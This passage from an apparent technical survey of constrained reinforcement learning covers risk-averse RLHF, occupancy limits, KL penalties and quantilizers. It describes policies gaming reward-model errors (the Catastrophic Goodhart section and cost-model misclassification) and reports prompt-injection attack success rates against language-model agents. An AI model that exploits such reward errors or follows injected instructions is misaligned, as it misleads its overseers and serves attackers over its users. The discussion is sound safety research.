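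The best pairing can change abruptly when two sampled costs swap places. Chittepu and colleagues smooth the pairing by adding a small reward for spreading each cost over several partners. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the smoothed pairing. It starts with a table whose entries are exp(−price/χ), where χ sets the amount of smoothing, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until both have the right sums. Because these operations are simple, the program can calculate how G responds to a small change in each quantile.

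The last step connects each quantile to the model's parameters. It uses the approximation of Li and colleagues, which keeps the direction of a quantile's gradient and drops the unknown density f(q). Ignoring the smoothing, each response gets a bonus of λ times the share of quantiles that are both better than the reference's and at or above the response's own cost. In the example, a response with a cost of −3 gets 2λ/3, one with a cost of 1 gets λ/3, and one with a cost of 6 gets nothing, as would one with a cost of 600.

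For a single quantile, dropping the density changes only the length of the gradient. RAD adds up many quantiles with different densities, so dropping the densities also changes the gradient's direction. The density is typically low in the tail, where the exact formula would magnify the gradient most, so the approximation gives rare high costs too little influence.

Another reason the tail has little influence is that reducing the third quantile from 6 to 5 would leave G unchanged, since the trained model would still be worse than the reference there. Training may still reduce that quantile indirectly, by making low-cost responses more likely.

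### Weights and spectral risk measures

RAD can give some quantiles more weight than others by multiplying the gaps in G and V by a function w(q) that averages 1. The same weights define a summary of the cost distribution:

ρ(C) = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq

If w never decreases as q rises, ρ is a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α, with zero elsewhere, gives CVaR. The weights can also rise gradually, as in w(q) = 2q or w(q) = 3q². Putting all the weight on one quantile limits that quantile, but ρ is then not a spectral risk measure because the weights fall to zero above it.

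The two gaps determine how much the risk measure improves:

ρ(C_ref) − ρ(C) = G − V

Requiring G to be at least κ therefore guarantees an improvement of κ only if V is zero. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition ("provided reverse violations vanish") and add that V typically approaches zero towards the end of training. However, RAD does not constrain V.

To see why the condition matters, let policy A be the reference and policy B the trained policy. B is better by 1 at 99% of quantiles and worse by 99 at the remaining 1%, so G and V are both 0.99. With κ = 0.9, B satisfies the constraint, although its worst 1% of episodes cost a hundred times as much as A's. If the rare cost were a million instead of 100, G would still be 0.99.

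Weighting the tail helps only if the weights are concentrated enough.

| Weights | Improvement G | Reverse gap V | Change in the risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 0.9 | 9.9 | from 1 to 10 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0.8 | 19.8 | from 1 to 20 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 0 | 99 | from 1 to 100 |

At α = 10%, B's improvement is still 0.9, because nine tenths of the episodes in its worst 10% have zero cost. The improvement disappears only at α = 1%.

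With equal weights, the constraint is looser than the expected-cost limit it replaces. If a policy's average cost is at least κ below the reference's, then G − V is at least κ, so G is too. B is a counterexample to the converse. The same argument applies to any other choice of weights and the corresponding risk measure. A designer who wants a guarantee could limit ρ directly or add a limit on V. But even a strict form of dominance would only limit costs relative to the reference, so if 45% of the reference's responses are harmful, a model with exactly the same costs satisfies it.

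Dominance over the pooled distribution also doesn't guarantee that the model does at least as well as the reference on each prompt. Suppose the reference has a cost of 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, equally common prompt. A model that swaps the two costs has the same overall distribution, although its answers to the first prompt are much worse.

### Results for Safe RLHF and RAD

The original experiment with Safe RLHF provides the stronger evidence that a learned cost can reduce harm, because people judged the results. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, collecting new preference data each time. In the second and third rounds, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of harmful responses fell to about 2.5%. When people compared responses in pairs, the final model rated 238 Elo points higher than the original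 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons, and 364 points higher for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness as the adjustable multiplier.

Chittepu and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they had first trained to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset in which people judged responses separately for helpfulness and harm. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 on the average cost. The two settings are comparable because the starting model's average cost was about zero. They trained each method three times, with different random seeds.

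The table shows the average share of responses that the cost model classified as safe, on test prompts from the same dataset. It also shows comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judged these comparisons, and the remaining ones were ties. The CVaR version uses α = 10%, and the quantile version puts its weight around the 90% quantile. Wang weights come from insurance pricing.

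| Model | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, quantile | 0.88 | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, linear weights | 0.94 | 34% | 29% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 0.96 | 25% | 26% |
| RAD, power weights | 0.96 | 30% | 21% |
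| RAD, exponential weights | 0.96 | 28% | 20% |

Safe RLHF, which limits average cost, achieved most of the gain in the share of safe responses over the starting model. The CVaR version raised that share by a further four percentage points, with almost no variation between seeds. Its average cost was slightly higher than Safe RLHF's, but its average over the worst tenth of responses was clearly lower, which was the purpose of the weighting. The quantile version produced fewer safe responses on average than Safe RLHF and varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With equal weights, RAD did about as well as Safe RLHF.

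Judging by the reward model's scores, the quantile, CVaR and linear versions were also less helpful than Safe RLHF. The versions with power, exponential and Wang weights were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and gave safe responses more often.

The main weakness of the safety results is that the cost model used in training also scored the responses in the evaluation. If it wrongly gives some harmful responses a low cost, training favours those responses and the evaluation counts them as safe. Cost models do make such mistakes. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about 14% of test responses, well above the four-point gap between the CVaR version and Safe RLHF. Cost models can also classify harmless responses as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples from a Safe RLHF cost model and attributes such errors to a tendency to react to sensitive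 words regardless of context.

HarmBench is a more independent test, and its results are mixed. Every version of RAD was much less harmful than the starting model. Against Safe RLHF, the versions with power and exponential weights had the clearest advantage, while the CVaR version's small lead was well within the variation between seeds. The quantile version had the lowest safe share according to the cost model, but on HarmBench it won more often than it lost.

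The differences are also hard to attribute to dominance, because RAD and Safe RLHF used different training algorithms as well as different constraints. Chittepu and colleagues did not test RAD's algorithm with a plain expected-cost limit. They also report G − V for each pair of models but not V on its own, so their figures show whether a risk measure improved, but not whether the trained model was at least as good as the reference at every quantile. The large rise in safe responses suggests that most of the distribution improved, though a few extreme responses could still have become worse.

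### Checking a spectral risk measure while an agent works

A designer can also limit a spectral risk measure without a reference or any training. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, do this for language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or web search. Before each step, their system samples several possible outputs and gives each a cost, using fixed rules and a language model's assessment. It then checks a tail-weighted average of these costs against what remains of a budget for the whole task.

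They tested the system with prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. With Llama3-70B as the agent's model, attacks placed directly in the prompt succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 87.75% without a defence and 71.25% with the best alternative in that test. For instructions hidden in material the agent retrieved, the success rate fell from 45.5% to about 14%. Performance on tasks without an attack did not get worse.

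Even if each step's risk is within the remaining budget, the same risk measure applied to the whole task's cost can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and each step costs 20 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing. The CVaR of one step at α = 10% is 10, so the check allows it. If the agent takes up to ten such steps and stops after the first one that incurs a cost, the total cost is 20 in about 40% of tasks. The CVaR of the total cost is therefore 20, twice the budget.

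## Limits on how often states are visited and actions are taken

To limit cost, someone must put a number on every kind of harm, but some requirements are easier to state as frequencies. A charging station can serve only so many cars, a motor should seldom run hot, and the owner of the warehouse robot wants every aisle patrolled about equally often. These constraints apply directly to the occupancy measure x, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair.

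### The flow equations

A designer can't choose these shares freely, because a robot that spends time in a room has to get there first. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the starting distribution, P is the transition probability, and the last sum runs over all pairs of a previous state s′ and action a′. These are the linear equations behind the linear program for CMDPs, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as conservation of mass.

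Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and can stay where it is or change places at every step. A step in the corridor earns 1 and a step in the loading bay earns 2, but opening the door to enter the bay costs 1.8. With γ = 0.9, the equations are

x(corridor) = 0.1 + 0.9 · ( x(corridor, stay) + x(bay, leave) )

x(bay) = 0.9 · ( x(corridor, enter) + x(bay, stay) )

where x(corridor) and x(bay) are totals over both actions. The bay's share can't exceed 0.9, because the first step is always in the corridor. Without a limit, the robot should enter at once and stay, for an average reward of 1.72 per step.

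With the bay's share now capped at 0.3, the robot should never leave the bay once it is inside, because using the door carries a large penalty. So x(bay, stay) is 0.3, and the second equation gives x(corridor, enter) = 0.3/0.9 − 0.3 = 0.033. The corridor's share is 0.7, so the robot should enter with probability 0.033/0.7, or 4.8%, at each step. The average reward falls to 1.24.

Raising the cap by 0.01 would add 0.008 to the average reward, so the Lagrange multiplier on the cap is 0.8. Subtracting it from the reward for a step in the bay lowers that reward from 2 to 1.2. The robot's two choices are then equally good, as in the earlier CMDP example. Staying in the corridor forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and entering now gives 1 − 1.8 + 0.9 · 1.2/(1 − 0.9), which is also 10.

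### A price for every state

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use such prices to impose separate limits on every state. The designer supplies a minimum and a maximum density for each state, where the density ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits per episode, or the occupancy share divided by 1 − γ. The program keeps two prices per state, both zero at the start. It trains a policy with any standard algorithm on the reward

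r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s)

then runs the policy to measure the densities, and updates the prices with a small step η:

σ₊(s) ← max(0, σ₊(s) + η · (ρ(s) − ρ_max(s)))

σ₋(s) ← max(0, σ₋(s) + η · (ρ_min(s) − ρ(s)))

The loop lowers the reward for states that the policy visits too often and raises it for states that the policy visits too rarely. It ends when the policy meets all the limits and only the limits it meets exactly still affect the reward. The loop outputs a single policy.

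With a finite number of states, the program estimates each state's density by adding γᵗ for every visit at step t and dividing the total by the number of episodes. In a continuous space no exact state recurs, so the program spreads each visit over nearby states (kernel density estimation), stores the Lagrange multipliers for the density limits at a sample of states and interpolates between them.

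A CMDP could in principle impose the same limits, with an indicator cost for each state. Qin and colleagues object that the usual methods would then need a separate value function for each cost, and infinitely many in a continuous space. Their method needs only one because it combines all the Lagrange multipliers into one reward. They also prove that the multipliers end up near their optimal values even if each round of training leaves the policy slightly suboptimal. But the proof requires a strongly convex objective, and expected reward is linear in the densities, so the designer has to add a regularisation term.

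Their main experiment simulates an electric car on a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The car chooses its direction at each intersection and its charging time at each station. One limit keeps the density of low-battery states down, and another caps the density of cars at each station. These limits conflict because longer charging fills the stations. CPO and two other methods for expected-cost limits also kept the batteries charged but exceeded the caps at some stations, even though Qin and colleagues had converted the caps into cost limits for them. The density method stayed within the caps and had the highest average reward over ten trials.

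The experiment treats 2,000 separate journeys as 2,000 cars, so the cap limits only a station's average load. A queue can still form when many cars arrive at once. Qin and colleagues also report occasional violations early in training, before the penalties have adjusted.

### Limits on action probabilities

A designer may also want to limit what the agent does in a state, however often it goes there. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, put this kind of limit into the same linear program as density limits and expected-cost limits. To give action a a probability of at most m(s, a) in state s, they require

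x(s, a) ≤ m(s, a) · Σ x(s, b)

where the sum over all actions b is the total share of time in s. The requirement is linear in x, so it has a price w(s, a) too. The resulting change in reward is

−w(s, a) + Σ w(s, b) · m(s, b)

Suppose fast driving has a maximum probability of 30% in some state, and the Lagrange multiplier for this limit is 1. The reward for driving fast there then falls by 0.7, and the reward for every other action rises by 0.3. For a policy that drives fast exactly 30% of the time, these changes average to zero. The limit therefore changes how the robot acts in the state without giving it a reason to avoid the state, whereas a penalty on density makes the state itself less attractive.

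DualCRL accepts any combination of such limits. It learns from batches of stored experience, adjusting models of the action values, the policy, the visit densities and the reward changes together. It outputs a policy and the reward changes that enforce the limits. At the optimum, only limits that the policy just meets change the reward. If no policy can meet a limit, the reward change that enforces it grows without bound. Updating the reward changes in small steps allows many violations during training, while large steps can make training unstable.

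De Cooman and Suykens tested the method on two small problems. In one, the agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. They capped visits to two squares near the edge and penalised sideways moves across two ridges, and after 20,000 steps the agent had learned a route around all of them. In the other, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, and they capped visits to every position in the upper right quadrant at close to zero. The trained policies swung up on the left, but the pendulum still spent some time in that quadrant because some episodes began there. No training method could have prevented this, because the flow equations require a state's share to be at least (1 − γ) · p₀(s).

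### Average measurements in a convex set

A requirement such as "cover the grid roughly evenly" is hard to express as a separate limit for each square, because a little too much time in one square is acceptable if the others are close to their targets. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) let the designer require that a list of average measurements lie in any convex set, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The designer supplies the set and a list of measurements z for each step, such as whether the agent hit a rock and which square it was in.

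Their method, ApproPO, treats the problem as a game. One side chooses a weight for each measurement, and the list of weights is λ. The other side is a standard learner, which receives the reward −λ · z and so tries to make the weighted total small. The program then measures the new policy's average ẑ and updates the weights in three steps:

- add η · ẑ to λ
- subtract the point of the target set nearest to the result
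- if what remains is longer than 1, shrink it to length 1

If the target is for every excess cost to be at most zero, the subtraction leaves max(0, λ + ηẑ), the usual Lagrange multiplier update. The three steps apply directly to cones, which are sets that contain every positive multiple of their members. For other sets, the program first adds a constant measurement that turns the problem into one with a cone.

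ApproPO outputs all the policies from training, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each episode. After T rounds, the distance between this mixture's averages and the target set is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus the errors of the learner and of the measurements. ApproPO only looks for a policy that meets the requirements, but a search over minimum rewards can also find the one with the highest reward.

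Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid where a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and where 5% of its moves are random. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the average reward at least −0.17. A diversity constraint also required the rover's visit frequencies to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 from an even spread over the upper right triangle of the grid, which raised the number of measurements from 2 to 66. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit after about 8,000 steps with or without the diversity constraint, with a reward similar to that of a standard Lagrangian method. The diversity constraint made the visits more even, and the Lagrangian method could not enforce such a constraint.

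### Ending training with a single policy

Many guarantees apply only to a mixture of the policies from training, including the one in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (November 2026). Keeping all of those policies is awkward when each one is a neural network, and averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) prove a result for the last policy instead.

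The agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible while its occupancy measure x satisfies a smooth convex constraint R(x) ≤ 0, such as a cost limit or a maximum distance from another policy's occupancy measure. The method replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a penalty of β · max(0, R(x))², where β is fixed. After each batch of episodes, the program estimates x and calculates how much a small increase in each entry would change the penalised objective. It then uses these values as the rewards for an ordinary policy-gradient step.

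For the loading bay's cap of 0.3, the penalty rises with x(bay) at a rate of 2β · (x(bay) − 0.3) above the cap and zero below it. The robot stops increasing its time in the bay when this rate reaches 0.8, so training settles 0.4/β above the cap, which is 0.04 with β = 10 and 0.004 with β = 100. A larger β therefore reduces the violation but slows training. On a grid task, convergence took about 2,200 rounds with β = 0.005 and 10,000 with β = 100.

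Wolf and colleagues compared the penalty with a multiplier method from 2025, which they tuned first. In their second task, SafeCartpole, a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a short stretch of track. The table shows the share of late-training policies that exceeded the limit by no more than a small tolerance, over ten training runs on the grid and five on SafeCartpole.

| Task | Method | Within 0.1 of the limit | Within 0.01 of the limit |
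|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Penalty | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Grid | Multipliers | 65.3% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole | Penalty | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| SafeCartpole | Multipliers | 70.0% | 53.3% |

The multiplier method alternated between violating and meeting the limit. Its guarantee covers only the average over training, where slack in one round can offset a violation in another, so whether the final policy is safe depends on when training stops. On SafeCartpole, the penalty method kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86% of the late checkpoints, against 42% for the multiplier method, so its safety did not require worse exploration.

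The theoretical bound on the number of episodes is much less encouraging. It grows as 1/ε⁶ for a tolerance of ε, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64. Wolf and colleagues think this is pessimistic. The proof also assumes that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters, which they verify for policies stored as a table but not for neural networks. In continuous spaces, the main difficulty is estimating the occupancy measure x. They fit a model of it by maximum likelihood, but the guarantee does not cover that case.

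### Targets for states and for overall action use

The occupancy measure can be written as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The row totals show how often the agent visits each state, and the column totals show how often it takes each action overall. *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Givchi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer set targets for the row totals, the column totals, or both.

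Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here it assigns the time spent in states to actions, and a high reward counts as a low cost. In the "unbalanced" version, the totals may miss their targets at a penalty. The program starts from a table with entries exp(r(s, a)/ε), where ε sets the amount of smoothing, and then repeats three operations:

- rescale the rows towards the state target
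- rescale the columns towards the action target
- replace the table with the closest one that satisfies the flow equations

This is Dykstra's algorithm, which also keeps a correction from each operation and applies it the next time that operation is performed. The final table gives the policy. Without the third operation, the algorithm would be much like the Sinkhorn algorithm in RAD. The third operation has no simple formula and requires known transition probabilities. Givchi and colleagues also derive a version that learns from samples, but their demonstrations use the exact method on a grid with about a dozen squares.

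On this grid, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side otherwise. One target allowed only moves down and to the left, in equal proportions. The agent met this target, but could then reach the square with a reward of +1 only by slipping. Another target required the agent to spend 90% of its time in one square. The agent repeatedly moved into a wall to stay there, but it never matched the target because no policy has those visit frequencies. An exact requirement would therefore have had no solution, which is one reason to use a penalty for states. A target for overall action use can always be met, because the agent can choose actions with the target probabilities in every state.

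### Action use overall and in every state

A target for the column totals places no limit on any particular row. Suppose the robot may drive fast on at most 20% of its steps, and people are nearby on 20% of them. A robot that drives fast whenever people are nearby, and never otherwise, meets the limit exactly. If the limit of 20% applied in every state, the same robot would fail, because it drives fast 100% of the time near people. The two requirements are

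Σ x(s, fast) ≤ 0.2, summed over all states

x(s, fast) ≤ 0.2 · Σ x(s, b), for each state s separately

Training can easily lead to the first robot. The overall limit penalizes fast driving equally everywhere, so the best policy uses its allowance where speed increases reward the most. If the robot is under the most time pressure in crowded areas, it will drive fast there.

Givchi and colleagues show that fixing how often a policy takes each action overall leaves much of its behaviour undetermined. They trained a cautious policy on a version of the grid where one square had a penalty of −10, then restored the original penalty of −1 and required a new policy to take each action as often overall as the cautious one did. The new policy met this requirement but took more risks. When they instead required it to visit each state as often as the cautious policy did, it behaved cautiously again.

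Enforcing a limit in every state requires a separate penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier) for each state. Some robot-training methods compute these weights with a neural network. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a person sometimes takes over the controls, and the method limits how far the policy departs from the person's actions in each state, with more freedom where those actions vary more. *BEE* (2026) uses similar constraints and reports that the weight stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the correction and was large in some of the others. A single weight would have been too high for the first group and too low for the second. The share of violations settled well above zero because new corrections kept adding states where the policy was wrong.

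Even the limit for each state, when written in terms of x, does not restrict the policy in states it never visits. Both sides are zero there, so the limit holds whatever the policy would do. If the warehouse layout changes and the robot starts to visit such a state, the constraint will not have limited what it does there.

### What an average over episodes hides

The main weakness of all these limits, as the warehouse robot's three rules for crossing the bay illustrated, is that occupancy is an average over episodes. If a motor may spend 1% of its time overheated, a policy can meet the limit by overheating it briefly in every episode, or by keeping it overheated for the whole of one episode in a hundred, which may destroy the motor. Even the full table x can't show whether the agent behaves the same way in every episode or switches between extremes, because both can produce the same table.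 *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) includes a proof that any average of discounted occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of a single stationary policy.

Discounting also understates late visits. In the two-state example, the robot never leaves the bay once it has entered, and by step 50 it is there with a probability of 91%. The bay's discounted share is only 0.3 because these late steps have almost no weight at γ = 0.9.

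If only one state matters, the remedy is state augmentation. A designer can add a count of overheated steps to the state and limit the probability that an episode contains more than five, which is an ordinary chance constraint.

Evenness is harder because it depends on every state. A robot that patrols one of twenty aisles, chosen at random each morning, covers all the aisles equally on average but skips nineteen on any given day. The usual theory evaluates visit frequencies averaged over infinitely many episodes, but in practice only a few episodes matter, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a significant mismatch between the two. An ordinary expected cost has no such mismatch, because averaging the frequencies first gives the same answer as averaging the costs first. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial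 Regime with Online Planning* (2025) introduced a method for optimising the frequencies within a single episode.

Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, add an aversion to bad episodes. They calculate the visit frequencies of each episode separately, assign them a penalty based on a property such as unevenness, and minimise the exponential utility of that penalty across episodes. The agent's state includes a running count for every state-action pair, and the penalty is applied at the end of the episode. The number of possible counts grows so fast with episode length that computing a full policy in advance is impractical. The program instead uses a simulator to try many continuations from the current position before each move.

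The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid where the agent can get stuck on difficult terrain, with 128 runs per setting. With almost no risk aversion, the cost averaged 0.167 but reached 0.93 in the worst run. With strong risk aversion, the worst cost fell to 0.48 but the average rose to 0.30, because the agent stayed in a corner and avoided the difficult terrain. Adjusting risk aversion changes the balance between typical and bad episodes, but it does not let a designer set a maximum unevenness or specify how often an episode may exceed it.

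## Keeping a policy close to a reference policy

Limits on costs and visit frequencies cover only the harms the designer has thought of. A developer who trains a language model on a learned reward rarely has a complete list of what could go wrong, but usually has a model that behaves acceptably. The developer can use that model as the reference policy and penalise or forbid large departures from it during training.

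### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the usual objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting it into J cancels the reference and leaves

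J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the unique optimum is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this identity to treat training as an attempt to match the target distribution π*. The derivation requires Z to be finite, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states explicitly.

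Suppose the reference policy gives a common answer with reward 0 80% of the time and a rare answer with reward 1 20% of the time. At β = 1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of the rare answer by 2.7, which raises its probability to 40%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 22,000, which raises the probability to 99.98%.

The weight β sets how strongly divergence is penalized but does not cap it. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, and reward model scores have no natural scale. The alternative is a hard limit, KL(π ‖ ref) ≤ ε. When the limit binds, the optimum has the same form, but β is now a Lagrange multiplier that training adjusts until the divergence equals ε. With ε = 0.1, the rare answer gets a probability of about 40% whether its reward is 1 or 1,000. *FERPO* (2026) includes such a limit and uses the policy that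 collected the training data as the reference.

### When the target itself concentrates

The penalty above is known as reverse KL, because the trained policy comes first. Forward KL is KL(ref ‖ π), which becomes large when the trained policy gives a low probability to something the reference often does. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum under a forward penalty as

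π(y) = β · ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-answer example, the rare answer gets the following probabilities.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 99.2% |

Both optima concentrate on the rare answer as β falls, but the reverse KL optimum does so much faster. At β = 0.01, the common answer, which is the worse of the two, still has a probability of 0.8% under the forward KL penalty but only about 10⁻⁴³ under the reverse KL penalty.

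A common view is that reverse KL makes a policy settle on one kind of answer, while forward KL makes it cover them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object that this intuition does not carry over to penalised rewards, where the first thing to examine is the target. Under reverse KL, any two answers satisfy

log(π*(1)/π*(2)) = log(ref(1)/ref(2)) + (r(1) − r(2))/β

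In a two-answer problem, the target gives answer 1 at least 99% of the probability exactly when the right-hand side is at least log 99, or about 4.6. If the reference finds both answers equally likely, a reward gap of about 4.6β is enough, which is only 0.0046 at β = 0.001. If the rewards are equal, the target concentrates only if the reference already does, and changing β makes no difference. With more answers, lowering β towards zero moves all the probability to the answers with the highest reward, divided among them in the same proportions as under the reference. If only one answer has the highest reward, the target collapses to it.

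*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a positive probability to everything the reference policy can do. It does, but a positive probability can be too small to matter in practice, such as 10⁻⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to the expected reward itself. The penalty only opposes that pressure.

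GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. By the formula above, two good answers are equally likely under the target if the rarer one's reward is higher by β log(p/q), where p and q are the reference policy's probabilities for the more common and the rarer answer. If the reference splits 80/20 between them and β = 0.1, the difference is 0.14. Their method raises the rewards of good but rare answers in this way. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, it increased diversity without lowering quality.

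### Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong

Many developers train language models on problems where a program can check the answer, so the reward is 1 or 0. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the same expected reward as one that gives many different correct answers. Dymetman shows that adding a reverse KL penalty with weight β makes only one policy optimal. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches the filtered model, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every wrong answer.

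The share of correct answers under the target, μ, also has a simple formula. If the reference is correct with probability A, then

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)

For μ = 90%, β must be 0.23 if the reference is correct 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman considers μ the more meaningful setting, since the same β can have different effects on different models. A fixed KL limit has this problem too. With a limit of 0.37, a policy can go from 50% correct to 90%, but from 10% it can reach only 43%.

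A loose hard limit on divergence doesn't resolve the tie either. If the reference is correct 10% of the time, the filtered model has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. If the reference gives one particular correct answer 5% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of log 20, or just under 3. A limit of 3 allows both policies, and both get a perfect reward, so nothing favours the more varied one.

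These results assume that the model can represent the target. Dymetman tested what happens when it cannot, using sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The filtered model spreads its probability over the nine correct sequences. The policy was conditioned only on the previous token, so it could not use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone.

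The same restricted policy could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the version that minimised forward KL from the filtered model to the policy was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference, so it gained wider coverage but lost nearly all the improvement in accuracy. Collapse can also happen without limited memory. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, which made it able to represent the filtered model, it still collapsed under gradient descent at small β.

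### Limiting how much likelier an action can become

For safety, the distance from a reference matters only if it limits harm, including harm that no cost signal measures. One kind of closeness gives a very general guarantee. Suppose no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, so that π(a) ≤ ref(a)/q for every action a. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designer knows it. Then

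E_π[c] = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ref(a) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_ref[c]

With q = 10%, the expected cost is at most ten times the reference's.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2015) proposed an agent that satisfies this limit. A quantilizer ranks actions by reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No other policy within the limit has a higher expected reward. Taylor intended it for cases where the reward leaves out something the operators care about, such as when an agent trades shares for profit without regard for whether it causes a market crash.

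The factor of 1/q often overstates the worst case. A policy within the limit does worst when it puts all its probability on the highest-cost fraction q of the reference's outcomes, so its expected cost is at most the reference's CVaR at α = q. With q = 1%, that maximum is 1 if the reference is policy A from the earlier table and 100 if it is policy B, whereas the simpler bound gives 100 for both.

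The limit has to apply to whole episodes, because the probability ratios between the policy and the reference multiply from step to step. If each token can be up to 1.1 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, a response of 100 tokens can be almost 14,000 times as likely.

### Large rewards at a small divergence

A limit on KL divergence does not bound the ratio of an action's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's actions, so a rare action can become much more likely while adding little to the divergence. For example, if the reference takes an action once in a million times, the policy can take it 1% of the time at a divergence of about 0.08 nats.

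Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a policy can stay close to the reference and earn a much higher reward without giving better responses. This can happen when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Suppose the reference's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1, so that their average score is 1.5. A new policy follows the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples from the top-scoring trillionth of the reference's responses, where the average score is 15,000. The new policy's average score is 16.5, but its KL divergence from the reference is below 0.03. If those extreme scores are mistakes by the reward model, the new policy's responses are no better than the reference's.

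By contrast, if scores exceed t with probability exp(−t), no policy with a divergence of at most 0.03 can raise the average from 1 to more than about 1.27. For the heavy tail, Z is infinite at every β, so the penalised problem has no optimum at all. (A real model with bounded scores has a finite Z, but a few extreme responses can still dominate it.)

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy without being any better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves true quality. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure is worth checking for but is probably not the usual reason training goes wrong.

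### Measuring distance between occupancy measures

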